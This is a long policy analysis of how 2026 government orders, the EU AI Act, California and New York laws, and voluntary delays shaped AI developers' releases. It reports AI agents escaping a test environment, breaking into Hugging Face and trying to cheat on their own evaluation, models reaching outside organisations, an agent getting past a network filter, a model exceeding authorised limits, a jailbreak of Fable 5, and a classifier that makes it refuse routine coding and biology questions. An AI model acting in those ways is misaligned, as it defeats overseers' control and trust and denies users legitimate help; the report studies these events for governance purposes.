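Many security specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director that had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and eventually more than 100. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's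 Frontier AI Models* reports that they also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks in future. Security companies gain from having such models, so the signatories had a stake in the outcome, but they were well placed to judge the technical claim. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, had read Amazon's report, which she received from Anthropic, and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

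Much of this dispute was about which risk to measure. Anthropic and the experts focused on marginal risk, or what this particular jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had. Officials were thinking about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for this view. Anthropic had itself decided that the version without strict safeguards was too dangerous for general release. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended on the safeguards, and if people could easily get around them, the danger was foreseeable.

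That argument is sound, but there is little known evidence that its condition was met. A narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, is weak evidence that a universal one exists, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. However, CAISI has not published its findings, and officials may have had classified evidence to the contrary.

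### The terms of return

Talks continued daily for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress". He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a known list of users more than any filter. However, Anthropic had already been restricting Mythos to chosen partners, so this first step relied on an existing practice.

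Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after about 18 days offline. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

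| | Before 12 June | After 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's availability | General public, worldwide | The same |
| Underlying model | Shared with Mythos 5 | Anthropic announced no change |
| The reported jailbreak | Worked | A new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases |
| Harmless requests | Fable 5 refused many | It refuses more, especially in routine coding |
| Mythos-class models with fewer safeguards | About 200 organisations, some of them abroad | A set of US organisations at first, with wider access under discussion |
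| Government testing before release | Already under way by agreement | Anthropic promised earlier and wider access, staff and computing power |
| Threat of export controls | Never applied to a particular model | Explicit, with no published trigger |

The new classifier is the only technical change that clearly came out of the dispute. It left users worse off, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged the coding problem and promised to refine the classifier.

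How much the order added to Anthropic's promises is harder to judge. The company had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing earlier that month. But some of the commitments are more specific than anything in the earlier arrangement as Anthropic describes it. Before a broad release, the company will give officials its safeguards as well as its models, so that officials can try to break the safeguards. It will also notify them when it finds a significant jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a system to score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use and how easily others could discover them. The jailbreak that set off the order would have scored very low on the first of these measures,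 if Anthropic's tests were right.

Anthropic might also have fixed the flaw without an order, since Amazon had reported it directly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as an isolated case. Anthropic considered the behaviour a borderline case within its margin of safety. Without an order, it would probably have fixed the flaw more slowly, or with a filter that blocked fewer legitimate requests.

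### Did the order reduce the risk?

There is good evidence that the order changed Anthropic's behaviour, but very little that it made anyone safer. No one has published figures on attacks with Fable 5 before, during or after the shutdown. If other models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, closing it did little to hinder attackers. The 18-day shutdown may have prevented someone from finding a worse jailbreak, but it also kept the model from people who were repairing software, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

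Any lasting benefit would have to come from the order's effect on later releases. In terms of the worked example, the order raised p, the chance of a penalty, for every developer with a comparable model. The penalty was also larger than most statutory fines, because it took a flagship product off the market for an unknown time. A company that expects such an order has a strong reason to show officials its model before release and fix any problems they find.

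Whether a developer has a reason to be more careful depends on what triggers the penalty. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he had used and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The standard officials applied seems to have shifted. During the talks they reportedly insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, which many experts consider impossible, but they settled for a filter that stops one technique. The Atlantic Council observes that the private settlement left no clear guidance for the next company, and proposes published criteria.

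Without criteria, developers have to guess what drives the government's decisions, and politics is a plausible explanation. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, but a developer could reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House protect it at least as well as good safeguards do, which would weaken the order's effect on safety. The order may also have made companies warier of reporting flaws to the government, since Amazon's report led within two days to the loss of a product Amazon had invested in.

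### The effect on OpenAI

OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 was partially cleared. Wingrove, and Metz and Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, both confirm that the release followed a government request. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", but there is no report of an order or a licence requirement for GPT-5.6.

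The day after Anthropic's shutdown, a person familiar with the events predicted that other developers would give way, telling Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global's report of the hearing. He was confirming the threat in public, but he spoke three weeks after OpenAI had complied, so his answer is better evidence about the pressure on later releases than about OpenAI's motives in June.

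### Italy's order on ChatGPT

The best-known earlier order came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, and concerned privacy. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, gave people too little information about this, and did not check the age of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

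OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users within about a day. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most due by the end of the month, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. Anthropic had no published list of conditions and had to negotiate without knowing what would satisfy the government.

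The ban produced its changes in four weeks, and some of them lasted and spread beyond Italy, since the right to object covered all of Europe. The order did not change the model itself, which remained on sale everywhere else. Users can also easily falsify an age declaration. In December 2024, 21 months after the ban, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the original breaches, including the failure to verify users' ages. OpenAI called this nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period and appealed, and a court in Rome has since set the fine aside.

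### The actions against Grok's image generator

In January 2026 several governments acted against Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. Users were getting it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in sexualised poses or almost undressed. On 2 January India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 16 January California's Attorney General ordered xAI to stop producing such images and gave it five days to show that it was complying.

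The company responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could make the images but did not make the tool any safer. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. This announcement came after the two blocks and the start of the British investigation but before California's order, so that order cannot have caused it. Public anger and the risk of losing advertisers and app-store listings also put pressure on the company to restrict the tool.

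Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after assurances from the company. The change was less complete than X had announced. In mid and late January, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised versions, even when told that the person pictured had not agreed. Reuters published its findings on 3 February, after both countries had given up their most immediate means of pressure by lifting their blocks.

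### How far three cases can take the argument

In all three cases the company changed its filters, notices or list of permitted users within days, and users who had lost access got it back within about a month. No government required a developer to retrain or abandon a model, and Italy did not seek a safer one. These cases are weak evidence of how a company would respond to an order to withdraw a product permanently, which it would have much more reason to resist.

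These cases are also a biased sample. Each began after the product was on the market, when an authority could point to a particular fault. An order before launch would have to rest on predictions. "Is informed" letters normally stay secret, and outsiders know the text of this one because someone gave it to Bloomberg. Other letters, or threats of letters, may have led AI developers to delay models without telling anyone. None of the companies openly defied an order, so the cases do not show whether a government would have carried out its threats.

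In the Grok case, anyone with an account could test whether the images had stopped, and the reporters' test showed that the company's announcement overstated the change. Outsiders have no such check on Fable 5. The evidence for its improved safeguard comes from Anthropic and from government testers who have not published their results.

The most informative comparison is between Anthropic's decisions earlier and later on 12 June. At first, it knew about the jailbreak and had heard the officials' concerns, but kept Fable 5 on sale. By 10 p.m. it had withdrawn the model, while still arguing publicly that the danger was minor. Its view of the risk had not changed, and the main new fact was a letter backed by criminal penalties. This is strong evidence that a binding order can override a developer's judgement about one release. Showing that the order changed the judgement itself would require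 evidence that Anthropic held back a later model it would otherwise have released. Anthropic has since chosen some delays itself, but they had other possible causes.

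## Have the AI safety laws in force changed what developers do?

The orders against Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each concerned one company's product and came after people were already using it. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that apply to every large developer and impose duties that begin before a release. The EU's AI Act is the best test of whether such laws change behaviour, because the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can have a model taken off the market. By early December 2026 the Commission had not used either power.

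### From duties to withdrawal in the EU

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough, or have enough users, to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The systemic risks covered include those from a model's development and use as well as its sale, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

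Article 55 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much a company must reduce a risk, how to do so, or how to measure the reduction. Each company can therefore decide what risk is acceptable, at least until the Commission objects.

The AI Office can demand documents and answers from a provider under Article 91 to check its compliance. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

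Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its basic documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal has no such condition and only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court might still expect the Commission to have strong evidence before taking this more drastic step.

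A request from the European Commission to withdraw a model is a binding order, because a provider that ignores it can be fined under Article 101. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

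This procedure is slower and fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June. A developer in Europe could respond before the Commission fined it. The fine is also capped, so if the model were valuable enough, the developer might pay the fine and keep selling it.

A developer can also avoid a formal order by offering to fix the problem. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the case. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Secretary was a similar but looser arrangement.

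The Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing these models but, as the European Commission explains, a company must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies some of what Article 55 leaves open. Signing is voluntary. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while one that refuses must show this in some other way. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

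The safety chapter, which includes a passage on risk culture, requires each signatory to define in advance the level of systemic risk it would accept. The signatory promises not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model that exceeds that level. It must also send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release.

But the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as it does under California's law. The AI Office could object that a company's limit is too high to satisfy Article 55, but it has not done so publicly, so outsiders don't know how high a limit it would accept.

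### Models that never go on sale

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only in-house. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the real internet, and they got in partly by exploiting weak passwords.

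OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from this finding and argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. Andrš considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones.

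The argument against coverage is that the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and that it exempts research and development before that point. However, Article 55 mentions risks from developing a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* gives the Act's explanation of the reporting duty, which applies when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital helps a court interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

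The Commission has taken a position between the two. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The Act would apply, however, if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This would let the Commission pursue the summer's incidents, but it would be a poor way to prevent future ones. A developer could use a dangerous model in its own research for a year, and the Act, including its duty to assess the risk of an escape, would apply only after the model got out. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg about a broader theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would give developers a reason to take care before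 anything went wrong, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption for research.

The Commission may not need to settle the question in OpenAI's case. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, so Article 55 may have applied to it anyway.

California's law is clearer because it explicitly covers extensive internal use. It also requires developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

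### How the Commission has used its powers

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office discussed companies' practices with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission said that these dialogues would remain its preferred tool afterwards and might become more intensive.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission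 confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The requests were legally binding, although Mätzler reports that they were confusingly titled "Simple request for information". For another group of AI products, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline to answer, from requests by formal decision. Article 91, which governs general-purpose models, makes no such distinction. It provides that the company "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. In practice the Commission may be more patient than the law requires, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request as the step before a fine.

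The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI, and how they monitor its use after release. The AI Office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received these questions, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

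A formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic now looks likely. In an interview published on 9 October, Virkkunen named both companies, along with several Chinese firms, among those that had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She said companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough. In her opinion, a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but the Commission has not used Article 93 to enforce this.

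Five days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats Euronews's account. KultureGeek says that each company received two requests in all and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

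In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

About five months will therefore have passed between the attack on Hugging Face and a formal investigation, and any fine would come later. A developer may have replaced the model by then, which weakens the threat of being forced to withdraw it but not the threat of a fine.

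The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Earlier in 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can call on the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible breaches (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

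### The state laws in America

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Just Security notes that neither state lets a regulator halt a release or requires a developer to reduce a particular risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations, for the main duties | Much the same companies as in California |
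| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Similar to California's |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
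| Start date | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, under Article 93 | No | No |

California and New York both considered stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a means of shutting a model down, and would have let the Attorney General sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would each have given courts some standard for judging a release. The laws that were enacted mostly require developers to publish information.

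From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require the annual independent audits that Tam describes. California does not require an audit, so its Attorney General relies on what companies publish and report and what insiders disclose.

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, the company treated it as its first model with "high" capability in cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without some of those safeguards, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework.

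The dispute was over safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex by customers, but not the extra safeguards against misalignment. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

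California's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating. No public enforcement action is known to have followed, and the model stayed on sale.

OpenAI wrote the rule in its framework, tested the model, and then decided what the rule meant. Its reading may be correct. To win a case, the state would have to persuade a court to read the rule differently from the company that wrote it, and the fine would be small, so the Attorney General has little reason to sue over an arguable point.

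The episode also provides little evidence that SB 53 had changed OpenAI's release process. OpenAI could easily have clarified the wording before the launch, and a company worried about a breach would probably have done so. Even so, the accusation would have had no legal weight a few weeks earlier, when the framework was only a voluntary commitment.

### What developers do differently

The most visible results of these laws are documents, and most large developers were already publishing similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI released their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Developers had also been publishing safety reports on major models for years before SB 53 required them.

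The laws led some developers to separate their legal duties from their voluntary policies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has a similar relationship to its Preparedness Framework. A separate compliance document gives a regulator a clearer text to enforce, but it also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them may carry less legal risk.

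Duties that companies had little wish to perform are a better test of the laws' effect. Since August 2025 the EU has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Companies have a reason to avoid publishing it, because it can help copyright holders sue. The Commission could not fine anyone for the first year, and Euractiv reports that many developers published very little or nothing. More than 30 companies received copyright questions in August, and each had either not published the summary or not answered informal enquiries.

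Some of those companies may not have been in breach, because they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale in August 2025. The pattern still suggests that a legal duty without a penalty has little effect when complying is burdensome. If companies publish many of the missing summaries now that the Commission can fine them, that will be good evidence that enforcement matters. But it would be evidence only about transparency, and a company may find it much easier to publish a summary than to delay a model.

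Incident reporting has probably changed more. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. OpenAI also described the attack publicly, so the Act was not the only reason the information came out, but companies choose what to include in public statements. The AI Office found the voluntary material insufficient, asked its own questions and received replies from both companies. Without Article 91, either company could have refused. This is the clearest change in conduct that followed from the EU's new powers, and it affects what a regulator learns after an incident.

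California's incident reports are confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that omits companies' names but should at least show how many reports the office receives.

There is less evidence that the laws have affected releases. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but kept it out of the EU until the end of February 2025. Meta's licences for some Llama models that handle images exclude people and companies based in the EU. Both decisions came before Article 55 of the AI Act applied. Meta blamed uncertainty about European regulation, and its main dispute at the time was over privacy law. Sora also launched late in the United Kingdom, where the Act has no force. These cases show that developers will keep a product out of Europe for legal reasons, but not that the Act's safety duties have delayed a dangerous model.

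Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations is the best-known case of a developer withholding a model while the Act was partly in force. Article 55 already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce it, and Just Security emphasises that no regulator could have demanded the restriction. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, before the Commission could require it. The company may have had the coming powers in mind, but it had already been sharing its models with American officials without being legally required to.

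The replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent in November may contain better evidence, because the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments after the summer's incidents. If the replies give the date of each change and the reason for it, they could help separate the effect of the law from the effect of the incidents. The Commission has not published either reply.

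## When do developers hold models back without an order?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed releases and stopped training several times without an order from any authority. A binding rule can only add to the caution companies would show anyway, so these delays are the best available comparison for the orders and laws. Some lasted longer than the 18 days Fable 5 spent offline under the Commerce Department's order, but the companies chose when each delay began, what it covered and when it would end.

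### The delays of 2026

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with stricter safeguards.

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

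The second pause came a month later. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other work, including training, in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

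Within days, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) also reports that the model performed poorly in safety evaluations.

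On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and to align it better with what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable successors.

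| Date in 2026 | Action | Trigger | Length | What the company gave up | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release | The model's cyber capability | About two months, until Fable 5 | General sales | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Training time | OpenAI's staff |
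| September | OpenAI paused training and other tool use by its most capable models | An agent's escape past a filter, or earlier incidents | Until OpenAI felt confident in new safeguards | Training and testing time | OpenAI's staff |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date announced at the time | The October launch | Anyone could see that it was not on sale; OpenAI held the test results |
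| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | Anthropic's staff, and perhaps its embedded evaluators |
| November | Anthropic adopted a wait before using new models in some research | Concern about AI that improves itself | 14 days for each qualifying model | Two weeks of help from the new model | The same |

Neither company is known to have estimated the financial cost of any of these delays. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

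Outsiders cannot see whether a training run has stopped, or whether the company had really planned to start it earlier. A company could also pause one run and give the chips to another, in which case it would give up much less than it seems to.

The 14-day wait is the only item in the table that Anthropic intends to repeat with each new generation of models. It applies to a model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models do. The wait covers research on making future models more capable, so it need not delay a sale. But it does restrict internal deployment, which the EU's AI Act may not cover until something goes wrong.

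Six weeks is also a modest delay at Anthropic's present speed. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, conducted a review with access to the company's internal data and staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take six months takes three, and a six-week delay would extend that to four and a half.

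### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes it useful evidence but also means lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Even so, Anthropic's 93 pages were more than double the 38 in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX.

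Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. This matters to investors because more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which quotes the warning. In an earlier draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

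Anthropic's revenue growth allows a rough estimate of what a six-week delay might cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19 per cent in six weeks. If all this growth depends on new models, and the delay pushes back every later model by six weeks, Anthropic would earn about 16 per cent less in each quarter than it otherwise would, or $2.6 billion less on the third quarter's revenue. The loss would be smaller if existing models kept attracting customers or the company made up the lost time, and larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there.

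The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. If the estimate is even roughly right, the company may have voluntarily accepted a larger loss than the European Commission could impose. This suggests that a developer's own view of the risk, or of its reputation, can influence its timetable more than the law's penalties do. A fine would still matter, since it would come on top of other costs.

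Anthropic can afford to delay a release in the short run, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its new shareholders cannot easily force it to hurry either, because the founders together control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Its costs put more pressure on it to release. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however business goes. Much of its revenue depends on how heavily customers use its models, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

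The prospectus also gives commercial reasons for caution. According to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, some dangerous abilities might appear only after release, and Anthropic might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Finding such a problem before launch would be cheaper. But the company admitted that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them properly. It regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and it told investors it could not guarantee that its judgement would be right.

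Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One developer's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money, which gives a cautious developer a reason to want rules that bind its rivals, apart from any concern for the public.

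The earlier draft called the returns on safety spending unclear and did not disclose how much Anthropic spends. The company has separately said that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One week's figure can't show whether that share rises when the company finds a new danger.

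### Promises that companies rewrote

A voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and Anthropic has changed its written promises more than once. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stronger safeguards at each level. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy still did not define level 4 as fully as promised.

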